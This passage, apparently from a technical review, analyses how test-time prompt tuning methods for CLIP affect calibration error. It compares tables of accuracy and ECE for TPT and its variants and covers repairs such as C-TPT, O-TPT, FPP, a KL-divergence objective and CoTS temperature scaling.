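
| Method | Accuracy gain, fine-grained | ECE, fine-grained | Accuracy gain, ImageNet and variants | ECE, ImageNet and variants |
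|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | – | 5.70% | – | 6.07% |
| DynaPrompt | 0.88 | 7.42% | 2.03 | 12.27% |
| TDA | 2.26 | 9.21% | 1.59 | 11.53% |
| TPT | 1.96 | 11.30% | 3.02 | 16.44% |
| R-TPT | 0.53 | 11.32% | 2.83 | 15.58% |
| MTA | 0.98 | 12.20% | 3.00 | 20.95% |
| DMN, many views | 2.26 | 12.89% | 3.50 | 20.15% |
| DMN, one view | 2.15 | 16.53% | 0.36 | 25.90% |
| BoostAdapter | 2.76 | 17.25% | 3.88 | 25.00% |
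| RLCF | 1.23 | 20.26% | 3.19 | 28.81% |
| TPS | 1.02 | 21.16% | 2.84 | 36.50% |
| ECALP | 3.54 | 32.21% | 1.87 | 52.95% |

Every method raised both accuracy and ECE in both groups of datasets. DynaPrompt's loss of calibration was modest, as Sheng and colleagues say, but R-TPT's and DMN's, which they also call modest, were not. R-TPT's ECE on the fine-grained datasets was as high as TPT's, and DMN's was more than twice that of zero-shot CLIP.

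Zero-shot CLIP's average ECE of 6.07% on the ImageNet datasets makes it look worse calibrated than it usually is, because most of that error comes from ImageNet-A. On the other four datasets in the group, its ECE averages 2.3%, and TPT raises that average to 12.8%.

TPT's increase in ECE is well replicated. Yoon and colleagues, who had no part in the benchmark, measured an average ECE of 11.7% on the same ten fine-grained datasets. Liang and colleagues also report the Brier score, which uses no bins, for the ViT-B/16 encoder. TPT worsened it on all eleven datasets except Caltech101, raising the average from 14.2% to 16.4%, so the increase in ECE isn't an artefact of binning.

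### Accuracy gained and calibration lost

On the fine-grained datasets, the ECE added per point of accuracy gained varies widely between methods, so the most accurate methods don't necessarily have the highest ECE. TDA gains 2.26 points of accuracy and adds 3.51 points of ECE, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio is 2.9 for TPT, 7.5 for ECALP (3.54 points gained, 26.51 added) and 15.2 for TPS (1.02 gained, 15.46 added).

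Across the table's eleven adapted rows, the correlation between accuracy gained and ECE added is 0.53 on the fine-grained datasets, but it falls to 0.08 without ECALP, which has the largest value of both. On ImageNet and its variants, the correlation is −0.07 across all eleven rows. Four methods there (TPT, R-TPT, TDA and DynaPrompt) have similar rates, between 3.1 and 3.4, but the rate is 10.7 for TPS and 55 for DMN with one view.

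Some methods are both more accurate and better calibrated than others. TDA, for example, has higher accuracy and better calibration than TPT on the fine-grained datasets. Giving DMN many views instead of one improves its accuracy and ECE in both groups of datasets.

Results with the ViT-B/16 are similar. Liang and colleagues tested TDA on eleven datasets, the usual ten plus ImageNet. TDA's individual results average 65.9% accuracy and 6.6% ECE, which differs slightly from the averages printed in the paper. TPT averaged 65.2% accuracy and 11.3% ECE. On EuroSAT, TDA raised accuracy from 42.1% to 51.0%, while ECE stayed at about 7.1%. TTL, which Sheng and colleagues didn't test for calibration, did far worse. On the eleven datasets, it gained half a point of accuracy over zero-shot CLIP and had an ECE of 28.6%.

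The clearest counterexample involves no tuning at all. Liang and colleagues took zero-shot CLIP's prediction for the lightly altered image and averaged it with its predictions for the most confident of the strongly altered views. The weight on each part depends on how similar the class vectors are to one another. The results for the ViT-B/16 are:

| Method | Accuracy, eleven datasets | ECE, eleven datasets | Accuracy, ImageNet variants | ECE, ImageNet variants |
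|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.95% | 4.33% | 57.22% | 4.98% |
| Weighted average of views | 65.21% | 4.00% | 61.86% | 5.03% |
| ZERO | 64.41% | 18.24% | 62.42% | 19.54% |
| TPT | 65.19% | 11.30% | 60.74% | 11.90% |

On the ImageNet variants, averaging gained 4.6 points of accuracy with almost no change in ECE. ZERO gained 5.2 points, but its ECE was nearly four times as high. Liang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated ZERO's confidence. If they used the share of votes, that crude measure may explain part of the high ECE.

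These results support the claim that methods designed only for accuracy usually make calibration worse, but not the stronger claim that gaining accuracy requires losing calibration. A trade-off could still exist within a single method. For example, TPT gets more accurate with more gradient steps, and each step probably makes it more confident too. Testing this would require measuring ECE while varying one setting of a method, rather than comparing different methods.

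### Which datasets suffer

TPT's average hides large differences between datasets. The ResNet-50 figures below are from Sheng and colleagues and the ViT-B/16 figures from Liang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Accuracy gain, ResNet-50 | Zero-shot ECE, ResNet-50 | TPT ECE, ResNet-50 | Zero-shot ECE, ViT-B/16 | TPT ECE, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Caltech101 | 2.0 | 4.50% | 3.98% | 5.91% | 4.36% |
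| Pets | 1.1 | 5.62% | 3.87% | 4.45% | 5.50% |
| Cars | 2.6 | 4.47% | 4.16% | 4.40% | 5.08% |
| Food101 | 1.1 | 2.69% | 5.15% | 2.08% | 4.31% |
| SUN397 | 2.5 | 3.82% | 9.03% | 2.24% | 11.23% |
| EuroSAT | 4.7 | 14.76% | 21.17% | 7.10% | 20.15% |
| UCF101 | 1.7 | 3.01% | 10.89% | 2.95% | 11.57% |
| Aircraft | 1.5 | 6.31% | 15.97% | 5.53% | 16.96% |
| Flowers | 0.4 | 2.96% | 13.51% | 2.73% | 13.59% |
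| DTD | 2.0 | 8.82% | 25.22% | 8.24% | 20.96% |

Four datasets (DTD, Flowers, Aircraft and UCF101) account for about 80% of the average increase in ECE with the ResNet-50. If TPT's calibration error on DTD is all overconfidence, its mean confidence there is about 68%, compared with an accuracy of 42%. Again, the gain in accuracy does not predict the change in calibration. On Flowers, TPT gains 0.4 points of accuracy and its ECE rises by more than ten points, while on Cars it gains 2.6 points of accuracy and its ECE falls slightly.

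Datasets differ partly because a model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its error rate. ECALP almost reaches this limit on the easiest datasets, with an ECE of 11.46% on Caltech101 and 14.35% on Pets, where its error rates are 11.52% and 14.50%. These ECEs are lower than its 51.65% on DTD only because ECALP makes fewer mistakes on the easier datasets.

That limit can't explain why TPT *improves* calibration on Caltech101, Pets and Cars, but underconfidence in zero-shot CLIP could. A reliability diagram for each dataset would show whether zero-shot CLIP is underconfident. Yoon and colleagues' diagram is for Cars with the ViT-B/16, where TPT makes calibration worse, so the evidence for the ResNet-50 has to be indirect.

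We can test this by checking whether other methods that raise confidence also lower ECE on these datasets. The first table of the benchmark's fine-grained results covers 110 combinations of dataset and adapted row, and ECE fell in 19 of them. Fourteen of the 19 are on Caltech101, Pets or Cars, and none are on DTD, Flowers, Aircraft or UCF101. On Cars, ECE is 4.5% before adaptation, 1.1% with DynaPrompt, 1.5% with TDA, 4.2% with TPT, 17.5% with TPS and 39.4% with ECALP. This pattern is consistent with a small rise in confidence correcting the model's underconfidence and a larger rise making it overconfident.

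CoTS allows a second test, because it returns TPT's confidence to roughly the zero-shot level without changing any predicted class. With the ResNet-50, it lowered TPT's ECE on eight of eleven datasets but raised it on Caltech101 (from 3.7% to 5.8%), Pets (3.9% to 5.3%) and Cars (3.8% to 6.1%), where zero-shot confidence was evidently too low for TPT's accuracy.

The figures for Cars make it unlikely that zero-shot CLIP is overconfident. Its accuracy on Cars is 55.8% and its ECE is 4.4%, so its mean confidence is about 51.4% if it is uniformly underconfident and 60.2% if it is uniformly overconfident. TPT's accuracy is 58.5%, so pairing TPT's answers with zero-shot confidence should give an error of about 7.1 points in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The measured error is 6.1%, much closer to the first. The same calculation for Caltech101 gives 6.4 and 2.4 points, and the measured error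 is 5.8%. For Pets it gives 6.6 and 4.8 points, which are too close together to choose between given the measured 5.3%, so the case for underconfidence on Pets depends mainly on the pattern across methods.

Which datasets are exceptions depends on the model and the prompt. With the ViT-B/16, TPT lowers ECE on Caltech101 but raises it on Pets and Cars. When Yoon and colleagues used the ResNet-50 and started from the prompt "an example of", zero-shot ECE on Pets was 2.5%, and TPT raised it to 7.0%. The Caltech101 result with the ResNet-50 is uncertain, because Yoon and colleagues found a small increase where the other two groups found a small decrease, and changes of half a point on 2,465 images are too small to interpret.

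### The starting prompt

TPT tunes a starting prompt, and the choice of that prompt can affect calibration more than the choice between TPT and another method. The table gives averages for the ViT-B/16 on the ten fine-grained datasets. CoCoOp is a successor to CoOp whose learned prompt also depends on the image.

| Starting prompt | Accuracy before TPT | Accuracy after TPT | ECE before TPT | ECE after TPT |
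|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "a photo of a" | 63.4% | 64.6% | 4.67% | 11.67% |
| CoOp | 62.7% | 63.9% | 5.63% | 18.36% |
| CoCoOp | 64.0% | 64.5% | 4.33% | 4.55% |
| MaPLe | not reported | 65.8% | not reported | 6.94% |

The MaPLe figures come from Choi and colleagues and the rest from Yoon and colleagues. Choi and colleagues also list results for the plain and CoOp prompts, but these match Yoon and colleagues' results on each dataset, so they are probably not new measurements. Liang and colleagues ran TPT from CoOp themselves and got an ECE of 17.5% on their eleven datasets, which confirms the poor result for CoOp.

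Before adaptation, CoOp's prompt is only slightly worse calibrated than the plain one, but TPT adds 12.7 points of ECE with CoOp's prompt and 7.0 with the plain one. It raises accuracy by 1.2 points with either prompt. With CoCoOp, TPT adds only 0.2 points of ECE, but it also raises accuracy by only about half a point. MaPLe has the highest accuracy in the table and a moderate ECE, but without its ECE before adaptation, we can't tell how much TPT added. MaPLe also adds learned vectors to the image encoder, so it differs from the other methods in more than its prompt.

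Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect how much calibration is lost. Liang and colleagues tried seven other hand-written prompts on the ImageNet variants. Zero-shot ECE ranged from 4.2% to 6.5%, but after TPT it ranged from 12.1% ("a bad photo of a") to 19.3% ("a high contrast photo of a"). "A photo of a small" had the lowest ECE of the seven before TPT, at 4.2%, but its ECE rose to 15.0% afterwards.

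None of these papers explains why some prompts are so much more sensitive. One possibility is that TPT's first step changes every starting prompt's numbers by about the same amount, but this moves the class vectors further for some prompts than for others. Measuring how far the class vectors move for each starting prompt would test this.

### DynaPrompt, SigLIP and larger models

DynaPrompt appears to be the second-best calibrated method in the benchmark, after C-TPT, with an ECE of 7.42%. Choi and colleagues reran it with the ViT-B/16 and got 13.62%. They used nine datasets, leaving out SUN397, but that explains little of the gap, because the benchmark's average for the same nine is 7.9%. On those datasets, DynaPrompt has a lower ECE than TPT in the benchmark (7.9% against 11.5%) but a higher one in Choi and colleagues' results (13.6% against 11.7%).

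The encoder could be responsible, though TPT's average hardly differs between the two. The two versions of DynaPrompt also seem to have behaved differently. With the same ViT-B/16 encoder, DynaPrompt reached 41.9% accuracy on EuroSAT in the benchmark and 35.9% in the rerun, where its ECE on that dataset was 33.8%. DynaPrompt carries its prompts from one image to the next, so the effects of a different image order or slightly different settings could accumulate over thousands of images. Until someone runs both encoders with one implementation, DynaPrompt's good result in the benchmark is weak evidence that the method preserves calibration.

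TPT raises calibration error less on SigLIP than on CLIP, but it also improves accuracy less. Liang and colleagues found that it raised SigLIP's average ECE from 5.10% to 7.24% on their eleven datasets and from 8.00% to 9.43% on the ImageNet variants, while the increases for CLIP ViT-B/16 were about 7 points in both groups. SigLIP gained 0.3 points of accuracy on the eleven datasets and 0.9 on the ImageNet variants, compared with 1.2 and 3.5 for CLIP. The ECE added per point of accuracy is similar for the two models, at 6.7 points for SigLIP and 5.6 for CLIP on the eleven datasets, and 1.6 and 2.0 on the ImageNet variants. SigLIP's ECE may therefore rise less because TPT changes its predictions less, not because it is less prone to overconfidence. Liang and colleagues tested only TPT and its calibrated versions on SigLIP, so it is unclear whether methods such as TPS and ECALP would be as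 overconfident there as on CLIP.

The largest CLIP model in this section's results is the ViT-B/16, which is small by current standards. The results may not hold for larger models, because TPT's effect on a single dataset can change direction between the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16.

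## Whether calibration can be restored without losing the accuracy gain

With the ViT-B/16 encoder, several methods reduce TPT's average ECE on the fine-grained datasets from more than 11% to below 5%, about the same as zero-shot CLIP's. Some add a term to TPT's loss, some replace the loss, and others leave the tuning unchanged and rescale the tuned model's output. They differ mainly in how much of TPT's accuracy gain they keep.

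### Spreading the class vectors apart

C-TPT began with an experiment in which Yoon and colleagues ran zero-shot CLIP with 80 handwritten prompts, such as "a sketch of a [class]" and "a blurry photo of a [class]". Some prompts with nearly the same accuracy had quite different calibration errors. The image vectors were identical in every run, so the difference had to come from the class vectors. The badly calibrated prompts had class vectors that lay close together.

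To measure this, they compute the centroid $\mu$ of the $K$ class vectors and take the average distance from it, which they call average text feature dispersion (ATFD):

$$\mathrm{ATFD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\|t_c-\mu\|, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{K}\sum_c t_c$$

Among prompts whose accuracy was within 3% of the best on a dataset, the correlation between ATFD and ECE averaged −0.70 for the ResNet-50 and −0.76 for the ViT-B/16. C-TPT therefore tunes the prompt to increase the dispersion while it lowers the entropy:

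$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} - \lambda\cdot\mathrm{ATFD}$$

Yoon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 50, or to 20 on the ImageNet variants. Across ImageNet and the ten fine-grained datasets, with the ViT-B/16, C-TPT lowered TPT's ECE from 11.6% to 5.1%, while accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.8%. Its weakest result was on DTD with the ResNet-50, where ECE fell from 25.7% to 19.8%. Yoon and colleagues also fitted an ordinary temperature to TPT's outputs on labelled ImageNet images and reused it on the other datasets. C-TPT had a lower average calibration error than this method and needed no labels.

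The reason dispersion should help is less clear than the correlation suggests. Confidence depends on how far one class leads another in cosine similarity. For classes $a$ and $b$, this lead is $v\cdot(t_a-t_b)$, which can't exceed the distance between the two class vectors. Moving the vectors apart raises that limit, so geometry alone would, if anything, suggest higher confidence. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) proved something close to this in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*. For an image vector that points in a random direction, they showed that the expected entropy falls as the class vectors spread out.

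### Other ways to arrange the class vectors

*O-TPT* criticises the dispersion measure itself. For class vectors of length 1, the mean squared distance from the centroid is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_c\|t_c-\mu\|^2 = 1-\|\mu\|^2 = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(1-\bar s)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average cosine between different classes. ATFD uses plain distances instead of squared ones but behaves in much the same way, so it can look good while some pairs of classes remain close. Suppose the vectors for "cat" and "fox" coincide, the vectors for "car" and "bus" coincide, and the two pairs point in opposite directions. The centroid is then zero and every distance from it is 1. That is the highest ATFD possible, yet the model can't tell a cat from a fox. Four vectors at right angles to one another score only 0.87.

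O-TPT penalises each pair separately. With the class vectors as the rows of a matrix $E$, the product $EE^\top$ contains all the cosines between them, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda\,\|EE^\top - I\|^2$$

For vectors of length 1, the second term is the sum of the squared cosines between different classes. It is 12 for the two coinciding pairs in the example and zero for the four vectors at right angles. To test the idea, the researchers split the Flowers images into halves by how similar the class vectors were after TPT. In the half with the more similar vectors, ECE was 16.0% for TPT, 6.0% for C-TPT and 4.8% for O-TPT. In the other half, it was 9.5%, 4.3% and 3.8%.

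*A-TPT* (2025) also works with angles, but it maximises the smallest angle between any two class vectors, which spreads them evenly. Fillioux and colleagues think that similar classes should stay similar. They argue that O-TPT's squared penalty, which pushes hardest on the pairs with the highest cosine, distorts the relations between the classes and inflates confidence. Their method, SoC, instead uses a Huber penalty, which grows quadratically up to a threshold and linearly beyond it, so the push stops increasing beyond the threshold.

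*D-TPT* (2025) looks inside each class vector instead of comparing classes. It treats the numbers in a vector as logits, applies the softmax, and penalises the divergence from a uniform distribution $U$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(t_c)\,\|\,U\bigr)$$

This reduces the influence of a few dominant dimensions.

A-TPT and SoC treat the most similar classes in nearly opposite ways, but Liang and colleagues measured almost the same average ECE for both, 4.33% and 4.31%. The exact arrangement of the vectors may therefore matter less than is assumed in these papers. O-TPT's vectors also remain far from the right angles the method is designed to produce. On DTD, Choi and colleagues measured an ATFD of 0.32 after TPT and 0.47 after O-TPT, which for vectors of length 1 correspond to average cosines of about 0.90 and 0.77.

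### The accuracy these terms cost

Liang and colleagues' objection, that these methods give up much of TPT's accuracy gain, rests on a rerun of four of them with the ViT-B/16:

| Method | Accuracy, eleven datasets | ECE, eleven datasets | Accuracy, ImageNet variants | ECE, ImageNet variants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.95% | 4.33% | 57.22% | 4.98% |
| TPT | 65.19% | 11.30% | 60.74% | 11.90% |
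| C-TPT | 64.57% | 5.23% | 59.25% | 6.67% |
| O-TPT | 64.05% | 4.77% | 57.51% | 4.97% |
| A-TPT | 64.12% | 4.33% | 58.20% | 4.34% |
| SoC | 63.95% | 4.31% | 58.12% | 4.87% |

TPT raises accuracy by 3.5 points on the ImageNet variants. C-TPT keeps 2.0 points of that gain, A-TPT 1.0, SoC 0.9 and O-TPT 0.3. On the eleven datasets, SoC is within 0.02 points of zero-shot CLIP on both accuracy and calibration, so adapting with it gives nearly the same result as not adapting.

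Other results are somewhat better. Choi and colleagues list O-TPT's accuracy on the ten fine-grained datasets as 64.1%, compared with 63.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 64.6% for TPT, so it keeps more than half of the gain. On the ImageNet variants, however, their figures show it losing most of the gain. Liang and colleagues themselves found that, with the ResNet-50, A-TPT kept 1.3 of the 2.0 points that TPT gained on the eleven datasets. It also had a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP, 4.55% against 5.38%, but that advantage comes entirely from EuroSAT.

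TPT's update step may explain the drift towards zero-shot accuracy. Jang and colleagues point out that each added term has the same gradient for every image, because the added terms depend only on the class vectors and TPT restores the prompt after every image. TPT's single step mostly follows the sign of each gradient component, so in any component where the added term outweighs the entropy loss, the prompt moves the same way for every image. If this happened in every component, all images would get the same new prompt, and the method would amount to zero-shot CLIP with slightly different wording.

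Nobody has measured how often the added term outweighs the original loss. But Liang and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, which change only the augmented views. The standard deviation of accuracy, averaged over the eleven datasets, was 0.11 points for TPT and 0.06 for both O-TPT and SoC, so the views probably influence the result less in O-TPT and SoC than in TPT.

### Starting from a less sensitive prompt

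Jang and colleagues explain the success of C-TPT and O-TPT differently. They call a prompt "sharp" if a small change to it can raise the entropy loss a great deal, and "flat" if it can't. Their argument begins with one plain gradient step on the combined loss, in which $\theta_0$ is the starting prompt and $\varepsilon$ is the constant contribution of the added term:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}}(\theta_0) - \varepsilon$$

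This is equivalent to a step from the shifted prompt $\theta_0-\varepsilon$ using the gradient at the nearby point $\theta_0$. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an established method for finding flat regions, also uses the gradient at a nearby point with a higher loss. On this interpretation, C-TPT and O-TPT would improve calibration because they steer the prompt towards flat regions.

To support this, Jang and colleagues applied O-TPT's term and the entropy loss in two separate steps. ECE stayed at 11.8% or 12.6%, depending on the order, compared with 4.5% when the two were combined in one step. They conclude that the added term has no benefit of its own. But the result also fits the simpler account, in which the two losses pull a single step in different directions, and the entropy loss regains its full effect when each has its own step.

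The paper's own sharpness measurements make the flatness explanation doubtful for O-TPT. O-TPT's sharpness was 1.16, only slightly below TPT's 1.23, yet its ECE was 4.5%, compared with 11.7% for TPT. ASAM, a variant of SAM, had a lower sharpness than O-TPT, at 1.12, but a higher ECE, at 9.8%. SAM lowered ECE to 4.2% but also reduced accuracy by three points.

The method they built on this idea works better than the theory behind it. Flatness-aware prompt pretraining (FPP) changes only TPT's starting prompt. Before any test image arrives, it trains a new prompt for 1,000 steps with two losses. One keeps the class vectors close to those of "a photo of a [class]". The other adds random noise to the prompt and the class names, and penalises any resulting change in the direction of the class vectors. The training uses no images, and for EuroSAT it took 18 seconds, compared with about nine minutes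 for the adaptation that followed. Replacing the class names with random noise raised ECE only from 4.13% to 4.25%, so the training hardly depends on them either.

On the ten fine-grained datasets, TPT started from an FPP prompt reached 65.4% accuracy with an ECE of 4.1%, compared with the 64.6% and 11.7% that Jang and colleagues list for ordinary TPT. The whole accuracy advantage comes from EuroSAT, where accuracy is 50.7% with FPP and 42.4% without it. On the other nine datasets, accuracy averages 67.0% with FPP and 67.1% without it. On the ImageNet variants, FPP lowers accuracy from 59.95% to 59.53% and ECE from 12.0% to 4.6%. FPP therefore preserves nearly all of TPT's accuracy, which C-TPT and its successors didn't do in Liang and colleagues' tests.

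One ablation helps explain why TPT damages calibration so much more with some starting prompts than with others. When Jang and colleagues trained only with the first loss, zero-shot accuracy was 63.5%, almost the same as before, but ECE after TPT was 7.1% instead of 11.7%. The same tuning step can evidently affect prompts with similar class vectors very differently. Adding the second loss, which trains the class vectors to move little when the prompt changes, lowered ECE to 4.1%. This fits the idea that overconfidence depends on how far TPT's step moves the class vectors, although Jang and colleagues didn't measure that distance.

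### Replacing entropy with agreement

FPP still relies on the entropy loss. Choi and colleagues remove it. Let $p$ be the prediction for the original image and $p_{\text{aug}}$ the average prediction over its augmented views. They start from the cross-entropy between the two, which is low when $p$ assigns high probability to the classes that the views favour:

$$H(p_{\text{aug}},p) = -\sum_c p_{\text{aug},c}\log p_c$$

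This alone would not solve the problem. When $p$ and $p_{\text{aug}}$ are equal, the cross-entropy is simply the entropy of $p_{\text{aug}}$, and the model can still lower it by making both predictions more certain. Choi and colleagues therefore subtract that entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(p_{\text{aug}},p)-H(p_{\text{aug}}) = \sum_c p_{\text{aug},c}\log\frac{p_{\text{aug},c}}{p_c} = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{aug}}\,\|\,p)$$

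The result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero whenever the two predictions match, even if both give every class the same probability. An entropy loss is zero only when the prediction is completely certain.

The gradient with respect to the original image's logits is $p_k - p_{\text{aug},k}$. This is the gradient for a labelled image, $p_k-y_k$, with the average over the views in place of the true label. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an entropy step of size 1 raised the confidence to 56% regardless of the views. A KL step of the same size raises it to 57% if the views average 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but lowers it to 46% if they average 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

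These figures treat $p_{\text{aug}}$ as fixed. In the actual method it comes from the same prompt, so the step changes it as well. The subtracted entropy therefore affects the gradient, whereas the entropy of a fixed target would be constant and have no effect.

Before averaging, Choi and colleagues also rescale each view according to its own confidence $\alpha_i$. They divide the view's logits by a temperature

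$$T_i = T_{\max}-(T_{\max}-T_{\min})\,\alpha_i = 10 - 9.9\,\alpha_i$$

At a confidence of 91%, the formula gives a temperature of exactly 1, which changes nothing. It softens all less confident views, often a great deal. For example, a view with logits of 25, 24 and 22 has a confidence of 71%, so it gets a temperature of about 3, which lowers its confidence to 48%. A view at 99% gets a temperature of 0.2 and becomes almost certain. In effect, the average becomes closer to a vote among the very confident views, while the others pull the result towards an even split.

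On the ten fine-grained datasets with the ViT-B/16, the complete method reached 65.71% accuracy and an ECE of 3.65%, compared with 64.62% and 11.67% for TPT. Most of the improvement in ECE came from the new loss, which lowered it to 6.18% without the temperature rule. The rule alone, with the entropy loss kept, lowered it to 8.70%. The ablation lists the complete method's accuracy as 65.37%, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from the main result. On DTD, the class vectors had an ATFD of 0.50, higher than O-TPT's 0.47, although nothing in the loss spreads them. Dispersion may therefore be as much a result of good calibration as a cause of it.

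The objective also works with other methods. With MaPLe's prompts it reached 66.05% accuracy and an ECE of 3.28%, and in DynaPrompt it lowered ECE from 13.62% to 4.04%. On the ImageNet variants, accuracy was slightly lower than TPT's (59.64% compared with 59.95%), while ECE fell from 12.0% to about 3.6%. Most of the accuracy loss is on sketches, where it scored 46.2%, compared with 47.5% for TPT and 46.1% for zero-shot CLIP.

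Choi and colleagues list several limitations. They haven't tested how sensitive the results are to the temperatures 0.1 and 10, which is a serious gap because those two values largely determine how soft the target is. They also haven't compared their loss with a version that holds the target fixed. The method relies on augmentations that suit the images and on confidence as a sign that the prediction for a view is correct. Their TPT figures are probably not new measurements, so the one-point accuracy advantage also needs to be replicated under equal conditions.

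### Correcting the confidence afterwards

The remaining repairs leave TPT's predicted classes untouched. The oldest is SaLS, the remedy of Murugesan and colleagues that restores each image's logit range. With $R$ for the range after adaptation and $R_{\text{zs}}$ for the range with zero-shot CLIP, the new logits are

$$z'_k = \frac{R_{\text{zs}}}{R}\,(z_k-\min z)+\min z_{\text{zs}}$$

The added and subtracted constants cancel in the softmax, so SaLS amounts to dividing the logits by a temperature of $R/R_{\text{zs}}$, which takes almost no time. With the ResNet-50, SaLS lowered TPT's average ECE from 11.3% to 9.3%, and Liang and colleagues found the same drop in their own run.

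Murugesan and colleagues also tried shrinking the logit range further. On the ImageNet variants with the ResNet-50, using half the zero-shot range raised ECE from 16.7% to 25.2%, and using a quarter raised it to 40.7%. TPT's accuracy there is about 44%, so with a quarter of the range the mean confidence must have been only a few percent. The model had gone from overconfident to severely underconfident. The best range was probably between the full zero-shot range and half of it, but the zero-shot model's logit range doesn't indicate where.

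Liang and colleagues therefore targeted zero-shot confidence directly. In a pilot experiment called confidence replacement, they paired TPT's answers with the zero-shot model's confidence. Average ECE was lower than with SaLS or C-TPT, but higher than with SoC. However, the confidence may belong to a different class from the answer.

CoTS avoids this by fitting a temperature $\tau$ for each image. It takes the six strongly altered views with the lowest entropy after TPT, the set $\Omega$, and finds the temperature at which TPT's confidence on them comes closest to zero-shot CLIP's:

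$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\Bigl(\max_k p^{\text{TPT}}_k(x_i;\tau)-\max_k p^{\text{zs}}_k(x_i)\Bigr)^2$$

It then divides TPT's logits for the original image by $\tau^*$.

Suppose zero-shot CLIP gives a photograph logits of 24 for "cat", 25 for "fox" and 22 for "dog". The answer is "fox", with a confidence of 71%. After TPT the logits are 25.6, 24 and 22, and the answer is "cat", with 81%. To keep the arithmetic short, let there be two selected views instead of six:

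| View | Lead of "cat" over "fox" and "dog", zero-shot | Zero-shot confidence | Leads after TPT | Confidence after TPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1.5 and 3.5 | 80% | 3 and 7 | 95% |
| Second | 2 and 4 | 87% | 4 and 8 | 98% |

TPT has doubled all the leads, so a temperature of 2 restores the zero-shot confidence on both views exactly. Dividing the original photograph's logits by 2 leaves "cat" ahead of "fox" by 0.8 and of "dog" by 1.8, with 62% confidence in "cat". Real leads don't all grow by the same factor, so CoTS finds a compromise temperature by optimizing that one number for 50 gradient steps.

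SaLS would have divided the logits by 1.2, since their range grew from 3 to 3.6, and given "cat" a probability of 76%. Confidence replacement would have given it 71%, even though zero-shot CLIP gave "cat" only 26%. CoTS gives the lowest figure because "cat" won by a small margin, which still affects the probability after rescaling. This may be why CoTS is better calibrated than confidence replacement. The advantage disappeared when Liang and colleagues fitted the temperature to the original image alone, which should give nearly the same result as confidence replacement.

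The next table shows average ECE on the eleven datasets with the ViT-B/16 for several adapted models.

| Adapted model | No correction | SaLS | CoTS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TPT | 11.30% | 9.94% | 4.28% |
| TPT from the CoOp prompt | 17.46% | 13.83% | 5.61% |
| TPS | 16.79% | 13.69% | 4.87% |
| TTL | 28.60% | 22.15% | 9.82% |

TPT's ECE returns to the zero-shot level of 4.33% with every prediction unchanged. On the ImageNet variants, CoTS lowers ECE from 11.90% to 5.30%. CoTS also depends much less on the prompt than the methods that rearrange class vectors. Across seven other handwritten prompts, its ECE on the variants stayed between 5.1% and 6.0%, while A-TPT's ranged from 5.1% to 10.3%.

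TTL is the exception, because CoTS removes about two thirds of its error but still leaves it at 9.82%, more than twice the zero-shot level. Liang and colleagues don't explain why. Because TTL changes the image encoder, it may affect the original image and the altered views differently. A temperature fitted to the views would then be wrong for the image. It may also be that 50 steps from a starting value of 1 are too few to reach the high temperature TTL needs.

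Liang and colleagues also combine CoTS with the weighted average of views that improved untuned CLIP, in a version called E-CoTS. The original image gets a weight equal to the average cosine between the class vectors, and the selected views share the rest. On the eleven datasets, averaging after TPT without CoTS gives an ECE of 12.3%, while E-CoTS gives an ECE of 4.31% with 65.22% accuracy. On the ImageNet variants, E-CoTS gives an ECE of 5.38% with 62.95% accuracy.

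These are good results, but the same average without any tuning already reached 65.21% accuracy and 4.00% ECE on the eleven datasets. TPT and the correction of its confidence together add 0.01 points of accuracy there. They improve accuracy more on the ImageNet variants, where E-CoTS is 1.1 points more accurate than the untuned average, though its ECE is also 0.35 points higher. For fine-grained tasks, the simplest way to restore calibration may be to skip the tuning.

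### Whether zero-shot calibration is the limit

When the target CoTS uses is badly calibrated, the adapted model is too. On ImageNet-A with the ResNet-50, where zero-shot CLIP is badly overconfident, TPT with CoTS still has an ECE of 17.5%. On EuroSAT, CoTS only gets SigLIP's ECE down to 15.1%, from 16.0% before adaptation. Users can't tell a badly calibrated target from a good one without labelled images.

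Restoring zero-shot confidence after adaptation would leave a model underconfident if the zero-shot model was perfectly calibrated and adaptation made it more accurate. Suppose zero-shot CLIP is perfectly calibrated, with accuracy and mean confidence both at 60%. If adaptation raises accuracy to 63% and the correction returns mean confidence to 60%, ECE is at least 3%, the size of the accuracy gain. This hardly matters for the one or two points that TPT adds on fine-grained datasets, but the much larger gains that Lafon and colleagues report on corrupted images could leave the corrected model badly underconfident.

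Other results show that adapted models can be better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP. On the ten fine-grained datasets, ECE is 4.67% before adaptation, 4.13% with FPP and 3.65% with Choi and colleagues' method. The KL objective improves calibration most on Caltech101 (where ECE is 1.6% instead of 5.5%), DTD and Pets. Zero-shot CLIP is underconfident on Caltech101, and probably on Pets, so a method that raises confidence by the right amount can be better calibrated than one that copies the original model's confidence. Liang and colleagues get their best average ECE on their eleven datasets, 3.85%, by adding E-CoTS to A-TPT.

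Average ECE has little room to fall further. By the calculation used earlier for DTD, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of roughly 2% on the ten datasets by chance alone. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the best repairs are therefore weak evidence of which one calibrates better.

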